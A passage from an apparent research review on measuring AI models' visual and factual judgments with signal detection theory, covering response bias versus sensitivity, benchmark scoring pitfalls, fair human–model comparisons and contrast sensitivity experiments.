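Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, 168,000 trials in all. The evidence was the average log-probability that a model assigned to its own answer, with correct answers counted as signal and incorrect ones as noise. Cacioli predicted that temperature would change only the criterion (c), as rewards and penalties do in experiments with people, but temperature also changed sensitivity (AUC). From the lowest temperature to the highest, c generally rose and AUC increased by 0.07 to 0.15, although the models gave fewer correct answers.

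This doesn't rule out using signal detection theory for images. Temperature changed the models' answers, and therefore which trials counted as signal. In a visual experiment, a trial counts as signal if the image contains the target, whatever the model answers. Cacioli's slopes are more worrying. They ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 at the standard temperature of 1.0 and were below 1 in all 42 conditions. If visual judgments have similar slopes, the usual d' would depend partly on the criterion.

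*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested the separation of sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) more directly. Six open base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Some prompts said that 20% of the texts were AI-written and others said 80%, which should change c but not d'. In 48 of 72 comparisons, the higher figure moved c toward "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer, so c couldn't move. Across all 72, the average change was 1.19 in c and 0.14 in d', and the changes in d' had no consistent direction.

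The separation was good but imperfect, since sensitivity (d') changed by a statistically reliable amount in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where answers varied enough under both prompts, response bias (c) changed reliably every time, while d' did so only three times.

Some values of d' were negative, meaning human texts produced more evidence for "AI" than AI texts did. A tendency toward one answer can't cause this, because it affects all texts equally. But simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the same texts well, with a median d' between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the type of text. A low d', like a high threshold, can therefore reflect a failure in the readout.

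*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models act when they should. On an existing test of when to call a software tool, two models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Like observers A and B, they had similar sensitivity but very different criteria.

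For their main experiment, Dong and colleagues wrote 1,880 questions about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a fixed rule to score how much each action would help, then fit a curve for each of 44 open models showing how its share of "yes" answers changed with that score. The slope measured sensitivity, and the point where the curve crossed 50% measured the criterion. They could estimate the criterion well for 21 models running without extended reasoning, and 18 of these said "yes" less often than the rule warranted.

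They then changed the criterion, c, by adding a vector to a model's internal activations and training the model to imitate the altered version. In four models tested on up to six other benchmarks, c moved toward acting in all 23 cases they could score, and AUC stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value wherever they could measure it. This is the strongest evidence of the three that a model's criterion can change while its sensitivity stays the same. But a model's criterion on the main questions didn't reliably predict its criterion on other tests, so researchers need to measure c separately for each task.

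### Do multimodal models tend to say "yes"?

Researchers often report that multimodal models say "yes" too readily when asked whether an object is in a picture. The usual test is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks questions such as "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present. The other half are about absent objects, which are chosen either at random, from the most common objects in the data set, or from objects that often appear with something in the picture.

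Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, ran all three versions on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old open model, with 3,000 questions in each. Their counts give these values:

| Absent objects | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.4% | 2.9% | 2.72 | +0.54 |
| Common | 79.4% | 7.5% | 2.26 | +0.31 |
| Often seen with a present object | 78.3% | 12.1% | 1.95 | +0.19 |

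The criterion is positive in every row, so this model needed somewhat more evidence than a neutral observer to say "yes". False alarms quadrupled from the first row to the last, while hits barely changed. The simplest explanation is that the cut-off stayed in place and absent but plausible objects produced more evidence. The value of c still fell because it is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, which shifted as the noise distribution moved closer to the signal distribution. A lower c on harder images therefore doesn't prove that a model has lowered its cut-off for saying "yes".

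The same model can appear to have a strong "yes" bias if the software reads its answers incorrectly. LLaVA's vocabulary has several entries for "yes" and "no", which differ in capitalization and in whether a space comes first. Jayakumar and Thilak tried a scoring rule that compares two entries the model never used to answer any of 9,000 questions. On the hardest version, this rule counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes". The hit rate rose to 95.9% and the false alarm rate to 56.1%, which gives a d' of 1.58 and a c of −0.94. Jayakumar and Thilak couldn't establish whether any published result used this rule, but none of the six papers they surveyed stated how the answers were read.

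Training can make a model more inclined to answer "yes". *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports POPE results for LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after further training meant to help it reject descriptions that nearly match an image. On the hardest questions, the share of "yes" answers rose from 43% to 62%, and accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points. These figures imply that the criterion c moved from about +0.27 to −0.41 and sensitivity d' fell from about 1.9 to 1.6. Training on the answers alone, without the special loss terms, produced most of the shift.

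Wrong labels in the test can also lower d'. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses corrected labels for part of POPE because some of the originals were wrong or ambiguous. If 5% of the labels in each half were wrong, an observer with perfect vision would appear to have 95% hits and 5% false alarms, which gives a d' of only 3.3.

A simpler measure of "yes" bias is the share of "yes" answers minus 50%, which *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) calls prediction balance offset. It is useful when half of the correct answers are "yes", but it isn't equivalent to c because it also depends on d'. At a c of −0.5, an observer would say "yes" 69% of the time with a d' of 0, but 57% of the time with a d' of 3.

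Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, found a tendency toward "yes" in a different task. They showed 18 open models two photographs side by side and asked whether both showed the same individual animal. Each of five species had 1,000 pairs at each difficulty level, half showing the same animal. The average d' was about 0.39 on randomly chosen pairs, and 17 of the 18 models had a negative c.

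The hardest pairs were either different animals that looked alike or photographs of the same animal that looked different. On these, 17 models had a negative d', from −0.93 to −0.09, so they were more likely to answer "same" when the animals were different than when they were the same. This suggests that they relied on overall resemblance, such as pose and background, rather than the markings that identify an individual. A specialist system for recognizing animals failed in the same way on zebras, with a d' of −0.97. The study didn't test people, so it can't show whether these pairs would also mislead them.

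In other tasks, models err toward "no". Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked six model configurations whether a red T was present among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, the older models GPT-4o and o4-mini were right only 50% and 54% of the time, while the two most advanced models were right 98% of the time. Almost all errors were missed targets and false-alarm rates were near zero, so GPT-4o must have answered "no" to nearly every 32-letter display.

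Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, found biases in both directions. They showed 19 models 66 real portraits and 132 AI-generated ones, one at a time, and compared the results with data from 1,667 adults. In the table, a hit is an AI portrait that the observer calls AI. Balanced accuracy gives real and AI portraits equal weight, and the figures for people are averages across participants:

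| | Balanced accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Adults in their 20s | 88.5% | 2.33 | about 0 |

Claude Fable 5 had about the same accuracy as young adults but much higher sensitivity. It identified every AI portrait but mislabeled 23% of the real photographs as AI. Under the equal-variance model, a neutral cut-off would raise its balanced accuracy to about 96%. The criterion, c, ranged from −1.10 to +1.45 across all 19 models but was close to 0 for every human age group.

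These results don't support a general "yes" bias, because the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task. "Yes" can also mean different things. In Kim and colleagues' study it corresponds to a suspicious answer, "AI", while in Rayeed and colleagues' study it means that two animals are the same.

A model can also produce many false alarms without having a low cut-off. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) describes models that report an illusion in altered pictures that resemble a famous illusion but don't contain one. The paper attributes this to training data, in which nearly all such pictures are real illusions. The models may say "yes" too readily, or the altered pictures may produce nearly as much evidence as real ones. Adding ordinary pictures that resemble no illusion would help distinguish these explanations, because a model with a generally low cut-off would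 say "yes" to some of those too.

### The criterion belongs to the model and the prompt together

A model's criterion can change with the prompt, so a model that seems cautious with one prompt may not with another. In one of Laubrock's tests, the base version of OLMo 2 labeled 89% of short chat messages as AI when the answer options were in one order and none when they were in the other. Kim and colleagues varied the four labeled example portraits shown before each question. Over six runs, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits, though some of these changes were random variation between runs.

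A published value of c should therefore come with the exact prompt, the order of the options and any examples. The comparison is fairer if the experimenter tries several prompts and reports d' and c for each. Averaging the hits and false alarms from different prompts before calculating d' can underestimate the model's sensitivity. If a model with a d' of 2 has a c of −1 under one prompt and +1 under another, the pooled rates are 74% hits and 26% false alarms, which give a d' of 1.28.

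Asking a model to be more careful may affect more than its criterion. When Cacioli gave two models a cautious prompt, they refused to answer 8% to 11% of the questions and their sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25.

### Saturated answers

d' has no finite value when a model gets every signal trial right or has no false alarms, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Rayeed et al. and Kim et al. both used the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of trials before calculating each rate.

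The correction makes d' finite, but its value then depends on the number of trials. Claude Fable 5's 132 hits out of 132 become a hit rate of 0.996, which together with its false-alarm rate gives a d' of 3.41. With the same false-alarm rate, 20 hits out of 20 would give a d' of 2.7, and 1,000 out of 1,000 would give about 4.0. Each person saw only ten real and ten AI portraits, so even a perfect score gives a corrected d' of 3.38. Pooling the answers of all the young adults avoids this limit and gives a d' of 2.41, so the model's advantage doesn't come from the correction alone.

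A single image can change d' considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled only one of the 66 real photographs as AI. Without that false alarm, its d' would be about 3.55, and with one more it would be about 2.90. Using more images would reduce this problem, as would making the task harder so that the hit and false-alarm rates stay well away from 0 and 1.

Saturation at the other extreme, when a model gives the same answer on every trial, is harder to interpret. Its accuracy is 50% on a balanced test and its d' is 0 or close to it, but it may still have more evidence on signal trials than on noise trials, with a cut-off too far away for the difference to change any answers.

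### Catch trials, forced choice and graded answers

Signal detection analysis requires, at a minimum, catch trials in which no target is present, because the false-alarm rate cannot be measured without them. These trials should include both ordinary images and images easily mistaken for the target. The experimenter should analyze the two kinds separately, since mixing them can widen the noise distribution and change the apparent d'.

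Forced choice removes the option of saying "yes" to everything, but it can still hide a bias. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2013) describes an observer that has to say which of two locations contains a target. If the observer sees well at the first location, it can choose the second whenever the first looks empty, and could be right every time while blind to the second. A model that looked only at the left-hand picture of a pair could do the same.

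Sridharan and colleagues solve this by adding trials with no target at either location and allowing the answer "neither". The blind observer would then keep choosing the second location when both were empty. Their statistical model estimates a separate sensitivity and criterion for each location. Experimenters should also swap the order of the options, because a preference for the first option lowers accuracy in forced choice even if the vision model sees the target clearly.

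Reversed questions can reveal a bias toward one answer word. Dong and colleagues asked both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. A model that needs strong evidence before acting should be cautious under both wordings, while a model that simply tends to answer "no" will appear cautious when asked if using the tool was wise and eager when asked if it was a mistake. Of 16 models tested this way, four mainly showed a bias toward "no", and 12 remained cautious after the researchers allowed for that bias. The reversed wording must be clear. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of text models, rejects questions that begin "don't you agree" because it can be unclear whether "yes" means agreement.

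The most informative remedy is to use the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no" as a graded rating. Suppose a model says "yes" to four images, two with a target and two without, so it is right half the time. If the log-odds of "yes" are 2.1 and 1.8 for the images with a target and 1.2 and 0.9 for those without, the model has separated the two groups perfectly. Moving the cut-off to 1.5 would make every answer correct. With more images, each possible cut-off gives a point on the ROC curve, so the experimenter can estimate AUC and check whether the slope is 1.

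Laubrock used this method to calculate sensitivity as d' = √2 × z(AUC), which made it possible to measure d' even when a model gave nearly every text the same answer. Laubrock also added up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer, and excluded conditions from the main comparisons if the two answers together received less than 30% of the model's probability. These precautions matter for images too, given the scoring error that Jayakumar and Thilak demonstrated.

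Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities. An experimenter can ask for a confidence rating instead, but the ratings may contain little information. In Kim and colleagues' study, models released by June 2026 gave confidence ratings at most 7.8 points higher on a 100-point scale when they were right than when they were wrong, and for most the difference was less than 2 points. The best model from July reached 12.4 points. When the ratings are uninformative, forced choice with swapped options and catch trials estimates sensitivity better.

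## What makes a comparison between people and models fair?

In Kim and colleagues' portrait test, Claude Fable 5 was considerably more sensitive than adults in their 20s. A difference like this reflects vision only if both observers had a comparable chance to show what they could see. People and models receive images differently, answer differently and are prepared differently for a test. Any of these differences can create or hide a gap between their scores.

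### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", so the mistake is a performance error. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence in a way that doesn't require a machine to know anything. For them, it is the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance is how closely the system's behavior meets that standard in an experiment.

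Psychologists who study infants rely on this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do expect things to fall. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthens the case that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar.

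Firestone suggests making comparisons between people and machines fairer by giving machines human limits, giving people a machine's limits, or choosing different stimuli for each. Elsayed and colleagues gave networks a human limit in a 2018 study of adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. People usually can't see the alterations, and some researchers had taken this as evidence of a deep difference between human and machine vision. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks, then altered a picture of a cat until the networks classified it as a dog. The alterations that worked looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also tended to call it a dog. Part of the original difference therefore came from the eye's limits rather than from how people interpret what they see.

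### Five points to check

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, ask researchers to do the following:

1. Isolate the property they want to study, because people and networks differ in many ways at once.
2. Align the experimental conditions, and state any differences that remain.
3. Distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary.
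4. Test whether the result holds for other stimuli and tasks.
5. Resist human bias when designing the test and interpreting the answers.

Their first experiment shows why the last two points matter. Each image contained an outline made of straight lines, either closed or with a gap, among 10 to 25 distracting lines. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was right 99.95% of the time after training on 14,000 such images, and people were right 88% of the time. But the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when Funke and colleagues changed the thickness or color of the lines, which suggests it hadn't learned what a closed shape is. People scored 91% with white lines instead of black ones. The researchers had chosen the best cut-off for the network on each variation, so a shifted cut-off can't explain the failure.

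Another network, trained to use only patches 33 pixels wide, still reached nearly 90% accuracy. The distracting lines were all fairly long, so a short line with a loose end indicated that an outline was open. ResNet-50 probably used some other cue, because it coped with images in which this one was unreliable. The experiment shows that an observer can solve most of the task without seeing the whole shape, though it doesn't show how ResNet-50 solved it.

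The two accuracies aren't directly comparable either. People saw two images in a row and picked the one with the closed outline, whereas the network classified one image at a time. By the formula in the previous section, 88% in forced choice corresponds to about 80% with single images, so the task raised people's accuracy. On the other hand, they saw each image for only a tenth of a second.

Another experiment reversed the conclusion of a 2016 study, in which Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or reduced their resolution step by step until most people could no longer recognize the object. At the critical step, the share of people who recognized it dropped by 0.71 on average, but the drop for machine vision systems was only 0.14 on the same crops. They concluded that people use features that the machines lacked. However, they had chosen the crops at the point where people fail. When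 Funke and colleagues instead searched for the crops at which a network fails, the network's drop was 0.99.

That figure comes from very few images, because the network recognized only three of the nine original photographs well enough to begin the search. A larger set also produced big drops, however. The figure measures the probability that one network gave to the correct answer, while the human figure measures a share of observers, so it doesn't show that the network's drop is steeper than the human one. But it does refute the idea that only people have a sharp drop.

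Firestone disagrees with Funke and colleagues about a third case. In 2018, Kim, Ricci and Serre trained networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from about six examples, the best network failed even after a million. Firestone considered human limits, answer options and choice of stimuli, found that none explained the gap, and concluded that it probably reflected a deep difference. But those networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues used ResNet-50, already trained on photographs, and got above 90% on every problem of this kind with 28,000 images. It still needed far more examples than people, who have a lifetime of visual experience. Even a carefully tested gap may therefore be specific to the networks tested rather than true of machine vision in general.

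### Can a test miss perception that is there?

In 2016, Carlini and colleagues distorted spoken commands so that speech-recognition software could still recognize them but people heard only noise. When the researchers asked people to write down what they heard, nobody could, and the researchers described the commands as unintelligible to human listeners.

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, made new clips with the same method but asked easier questions. They recruited 100 people for each of five experiments, in which guessing would give 50%:

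| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Pick the speech from two clips, one of which is the other played backward | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the next word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Choose the next word after hearing the clip once, before seeing the options | 69.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken problem such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

The listeners had understood more than they could write down. To transcribe a phrase, a person has to catch nearly every word and be willing to guess at the rest, and the scoring gives no credit for hearing part of it. A listener may need only one or two words to choose how a familiar phrase ends. The arithmetic problems require more, although a listener who caught only "minus" could do better than chance by choosing the smaller number. Lepori and Firestone found that accuracy was still 67.8% on trials where this strategy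 gives the wrong answer.

Listeners were wrong about a third of the time, and a repeat of the two-clip experiment found only 63.8% accuracy, so the gap between people and software narrowed but didn't disappear. The difference between the first two rows mostly reflects the task, since d' is about 0.77 with two clips and 0.62 with one.

Tests can miss abilities that models have, too. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank, who asked language models which of two sentences was better English, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each sentence, and these often showed better grammar than the answers did. For images, a researcher can train a classifier on a model's internal activations, as in the earlier experiment on direction of motion. But van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues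 (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, warn that a powerful classifier may learn the task itself, and that a model may never use the information a classifier can extract. Such a result shows that the information is available, but not that the model sees it.

A sensitive test doesn't always narrow the gap between people and models. Lepori and Firestone point out that people would fail any test of commands at ultrasonic frequencies, because they can't hear them. A difference that remains in a sensitive test is more convincing than one that appears only in free descriptions.

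### Matching what each observer receives

**Size.** A model receives a certain number of pixels, but the size of an image for a person depends on the screen and the viewing distance. Vision scientists express it as visual angle, the angle that an object spans at the eye:

angle = 2 × arctan(size / (2 × distance))

Funke and colleagues seated people 60 cm from a screen with pixels about 0.25 mm wide. A letter 10 pixels tall on that screen measures 2.5 mm and spans 14 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). A person with 20/20 vision can read letters of 5 arcminutes, so this one is easy to read at 60 cm. From 180 cm away, it spans 4.8 arcminutes, and many people would misread it. The model receives the same 10 pixels at either distance, unless its software shrinks the image. If the software reduces a picture from 1,024 to 336 pixels, the letter is only 3.3 pixels tall, which is too few to draw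 most letters. An experimenter could therefore make either the person or the model perform very poorly by changing the viewing distance or the image size, even with the same original file.

People need time to move their eyes around an image because they see sharply only at the center of their gaze. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that viewing conditions changed human accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. A model has no viewing time, but it may have a limit on how much reasoning it can write before answering. Millière and Rathkopf describe models that fail with a low limit and succeed with a higher one. A comparison favors whichever side has the looser limit, as when people see an image only briefly but the model can reason at length.

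A two-second video at 30 frames per second has 60 frames, but a model that samples one frame per second receives about two of them. If dots in the video move 2 pixels per frame, they move 60 pixels between the sampled frames, and in a dense field there is no way to tell which dot went where. This is a serious problem for noise videos in which only motion reveals the content. To make the comparison fair, the experimenter can either send the model every frame or show people only the frames the model gets.

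**Brightness and color.** On a typical monitor, the light from a pixel is roughly proportional to its value raised to the power of 2.2. Suppose a pattern has stripes with pixel values of 120 and 130. Its contrast is 4% when calculated from the pixel values, (130 − 120)/(130 + 120), but 8.8% in the light that reaches the eye. Recording a person's threshold as 4% would therefore make human vision look about twice as sensitive as it is. Funke and colleagues avoided this by adjusting their monitor so that light was proportional to pixel value. Firestone notes that some adversarial alterations are too slight to change any value on an 8-bit display, so they never reach the viewer. Color needs the same care because a display can alter the colors in an image.

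### Matching the task

**Instructions and practice.** Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study in which people matched verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences better than language models did. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received only the test. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The same mismatch can easily occur with images. Funke and colleagues gave people 48 practice trials with each new line color and feedback after every answer, which a model wouldn't get unless the experimenter put it in the prompt.

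Whether a comparison is fair depends partly on the answer format. Some image classifiers confidently label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person might describe the same pattern as gray bars on a swirling background, but the classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone restricted people's answers in a similar way, people chose the classifier's label more often than chance. However, Funke and colleagues cite work by Dujmović and colleagues in which the size of this agreement depended heavily on the choice of images and labels.

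A fair comparison gives people and models the same number of attempts. Researchers often count an image classifier as correct if the right label is among its top five, while a person usually gives one answer. Repeated sampling can be just as misleading, because a model that guesses five times independently on a two-option question will be right at least once 97% of the time.

If people can zoom in on an image, a model without a cropping tool is at a disadvantage. But adding the tool means the experimenter is testing a system that includes the software around the model, as van Duijn and colleagues explain. Even with a zoom tool, several models in *ViRA* (2026) often answered without zooming. Commercial models zoomed two to three times per image but covered the relevant object less often than a small model trained for the task.

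In *VisualNeedle* (2026), access to tools raised the accuracy of one model specialized in visual search from 6.00% to 8.33% and lowered that of another from 9.00% to 7.67%. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) describes models that learned to answer in a single pass without the tool and outperform similar models that zoom. Scores with and without tools are both informative, but they describe different systems. The same is true of code, which lets a model measure a line or count pixels instead of judging by eye.

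### Two opposite errors

One error is anthropomorphism, which here means assuming that a model sees as people do because its answers are similar. Drawing that conclusion from ResNet-50's 99.95% score alone would be an example. Funke and colleagues give another example, involving a network that reproduced the "rotating snakes" illusion, in which a still picture seems to move. In people, the illusion depends on small eye movements or blinks. The network had neither, so it must have produced the effect in some other way.

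The opposite error is to deny an ability because a model doesn't show it in a human way. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of this error. One is treating every failure as proof that the ability is missing, and the other is dismissing a success because the method isn't human. They argue that the method should be general but doesn't have to be humanlike. A network that adds numbers with an unfamiliar algorithm can add, but one that looks up memorized sums can't. By this standard, ResNet-50's method for finding closed outlines falls short because it failed when the lines changed color. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that critics often compare machines with an inflated idea of human ability. People made mistakes on the outlines too, missing 12% of them.

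The best argument for looking beyond a model's failures is that models said to lack an ability have shown it after small changes to the task, as in Lampinen's experiment. Underestimating a model can also cause practical harm. Someone might publish a photograph believing that no model can read the name badge in it, when a model could read it after cropping the image.

The best argument on the other side is that if every failure can be blamed on the prompt, the format or the lack of a tool, no result will ever count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute of this kind over letter puzzles, where models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, and another blamed their poor counting. Researchers should accept an explanation like this only if removing the obstacle restores performance,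 as it did for Lampinen's.

An overseer, meaning a person or system that relies on a model's reports to supervise something, may care only about end-to-end performance, from the camera to the report, and not about competence. If a model watching a warehouse camera fails to report an injured worker, the consequences are the same whether the encoder, the resizing or the readout was at fault. Lepori and Firestone switched from pairs of clips to single ones for a similar reason, since people don't hear a hidden command next to the same command played backward in daily life. The 62.2% figure probably still overstates how often people would notice a hidden command, because the participants knew they were listening for speech.

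Overseers should start from end-to-end performance because it reflects the reports they will receive, but the results apply only to the system tested. If the warehouse model misses workers because its software shrinks the image, sending it crops may solve the problem, but crops won't help much if the encoder can't represent a person lying down. An overseer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy and to judge whether an old test still applies after the camera or software changes.

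### A protocol for comparisons

A comparison between people and models should meet these conditions:

1. **Define the claim and the system.** State whether the claim is about what a model can see or how well a complete system works. Record the model version, prompt, resizing, frame sampling, reasoning limit and tools.
2. **Match the stimuli.** Show both observers the same new images or videos. Report size in pixels at the model's input and in degrees for people, as well as exposure time, frame rate and monitor calibration.
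3. **Match the task.** Give both the same instructions, examples, feedback, answer options and number of attempts. Where this is impossible, vary the condition to see how much it matters.
4. **Use a sensitive test.** Prefer forced choice or graded answers to free description. Include catch trials, and some easy trials to confirm that both observers understand the task.
5. **Test people properly.** Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend running a pilot, randomizing the order of trials, limiting fatigue and demands on memory, and excluding members of the research team. They also ask researchers to report how much participants differ.
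6. **Report the human conditions.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they had. The same details are useful for vision.
7. **Challenge the result.** If there is a gap, remove the most likely mismatch and test again. If there isn't one, change details that shouldn't matter, such as line color, and check that both observers still succeed.
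8. **Test the system as people will use it.** If an overseer will rely on the results, add a test with the real cameras, software and prompts, and compare it with people who have their usual time and equipment.

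## How do models compare with people on still images?

Researchers have compared models with people on faint patterns, colors, magnitudes, materials and visual search. Few of these comparisons meet every condition of the protocol above, so they usually show the direction of a gap more reliably than its size.

### The contrast sensitivity function

An observer's contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the contrast threshold. A person who can just detect a pattern at 0.5% contrast has a sensitivity of 200, while a model that needs 10% contrast has a sensitivity of 10. Unlike d', contrast sensitivity can change when the observer's criterion changes.

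Contrast sensitivity depends on how fine a pattern is, measured by its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle. The contrast sensitivity function plots this relationship. For people, it is an arch that peaks somewhere between 2 and 6 cycles per degree, depending on brightness and other conditions. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, attribute the lower sensitivity to coarse patterns to nerve cells that inhibit their neighbors, which also helps people ignore gradual changes in lighting. The eye's optics blur fine patterns, which lowers sensitivity to them.

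The curve predicts what a person can see from a given distance. When a viewer doubles their distance from stripes at 8 cycles per degree, the stripes shift to 16 cycles per degree and need more contrast to stay visible.

### Eight models and a yes/no question

A model has no viewing distance, so the experimenter has to assume how many pixels span one degree of visual angle. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (*Neural Networks*, 2026) assumed 64, so a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels counts as 8 cycles per degree. They filtered random noise to keep only a narrow band of spatial frequencies. The finest band was at 32 cycles per degree, where a cycle is two pixels wide.

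For every combination of frequency, contrast and prompt, they showed a model ten different noise images and recorded how often it answered "yes". They used the Weibull fit and the 50% threshold to calculate contrast sensitivity at each frequency, then averaged it over the 25 prompts. They compared the resulting curves with a standard human curve. In the table, the correlation measures how closely the shape of a model's curve matches the human one, and the root-mean-square error is the typical distance between the two curves in units of contrast sensitivity.

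| Model | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma 8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3 2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

No model matched both the shape and the scale of the human curve. The two that best matched its shape tied for the largest error. Correlation ignores scale, so a model a hundred times less sensitive than people at every frequency could still have a correlation of 1. A model that detected nothing would have an error equal to the root-mean-square height of the human curve. Seven of the eight errors lie between 125 and 132, which suggests that most of these models were so insensitive that their error mainly reflects the height of the human curve.

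Some models appeared more sensitive than people to fine patterns, but this result depends on the assumed viewing distance. At 32 pixels per degree instead of 64, every model's sensitivity curve would shift to half the frequency, and the point where it crosses the human curve would move. People lose fine patterns largely because of the eye's optics, and they can see them again by leaning closer to the screen.

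The wording of the prompt also changed the estimates, most of all for the InternVL2.5 models. Ten prompts varied the noun, ten added a word such as "visible" or "discernible", and five changed the word order. The prompts were not all equivalent, since an observer who sees filtered noise clearly could answer "yes" when asked if there is "a noise" on the image and "no" when asked if there is "a design". LLaVA-1.5 gave more consistent answers, but consistency is not evidence of good vision, because a model that always answers "yes" is also consistent.

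A further experiment suggests that the curves capture something about vision. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues removed one band of frequencies at a time from photographs, or added noise in that band, while keeping the total distortion constant. The two InternVL3 models lost the most classification accuracy at the frequencies where their contrast sensitivity peaked. A general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't produce this match. But they show it for only two models, both from the same family.

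### How a tendency to say yes passes for sensitivity

Since the fitted formula has no guess rate, it attributes every "yes" to the pattern. Suppose four models have identical vision. The probability that they see a pattern at contrast c is 1 − exp(−(c/0.2)²). When they see nothing, they say "yes" anyway on a fixed share of trials, g. The probability of a "yes" is then:

P(yes) = g + (1 − g)(1 − exp(−(c/0.2)²))

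The point where this reaches 50% depends heavily on g:

| "Yes" to a blank patch | Contrast at 50% "yes" | Apparent contrast sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7% | 6.0 |
| 20% | 13.7% | 7.3 |
| 40% | 8.5% | 11.7 |
| 48% | 4.0% | 25 |

The last model appears four times as sensitive as the first, although it sees exactly the same patterns. At a 50% false-alarm rate, the threshold would be zero and the apparent sensitivity infinite. A strict criterion lowers apparent sensitivity, so it, unlike a tendency to say "yes", could account for some of the low sensitivity to coarse patterns.

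One fix is to measure the false-alarm rate and include it in the fit. The experiment included ten zero-contrast images for each prompt, but noise at zero contrast is uniform gray, so the ten were presumably identical. A deterministic model would give the same answer to all ten, so its false-alarm rate for a prompt could only be 0% or 100%. Blank patches that differ slightly in brightness would give a usable rate.

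Another fix is to define the threshold as the contrast at which d' reaches 1. A model with a 40% false-alarm rate reaches that point when it responds "yes" to 77% of the patterns, and a model with a 5% rate reaches it at 26%. The 50% rule would set the threshold too low for the first model and too high for the second.

These two corrections can disagree, because a guess rate treats false alarms as guesses unrelated to the evidence, while d' treats them as the result of a low cut-off. Forced choice makes the cut-off matter less. The experimenter shows a blank patch beside a patterned one, asks which has the pattern, and swaps their positions across trials. Kumaran and colleagues clearly separated bias from sensitivity with a similar design, in which Qwen 2.5 7B compared two stimuli. When the two sizes were equal, the model answered "below" on only about 12.5% of trials. This bias shifted the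 midpoint of the curve, but the slope still measured how finely the model could tell sizes apart.

### Contrast inside the encoder

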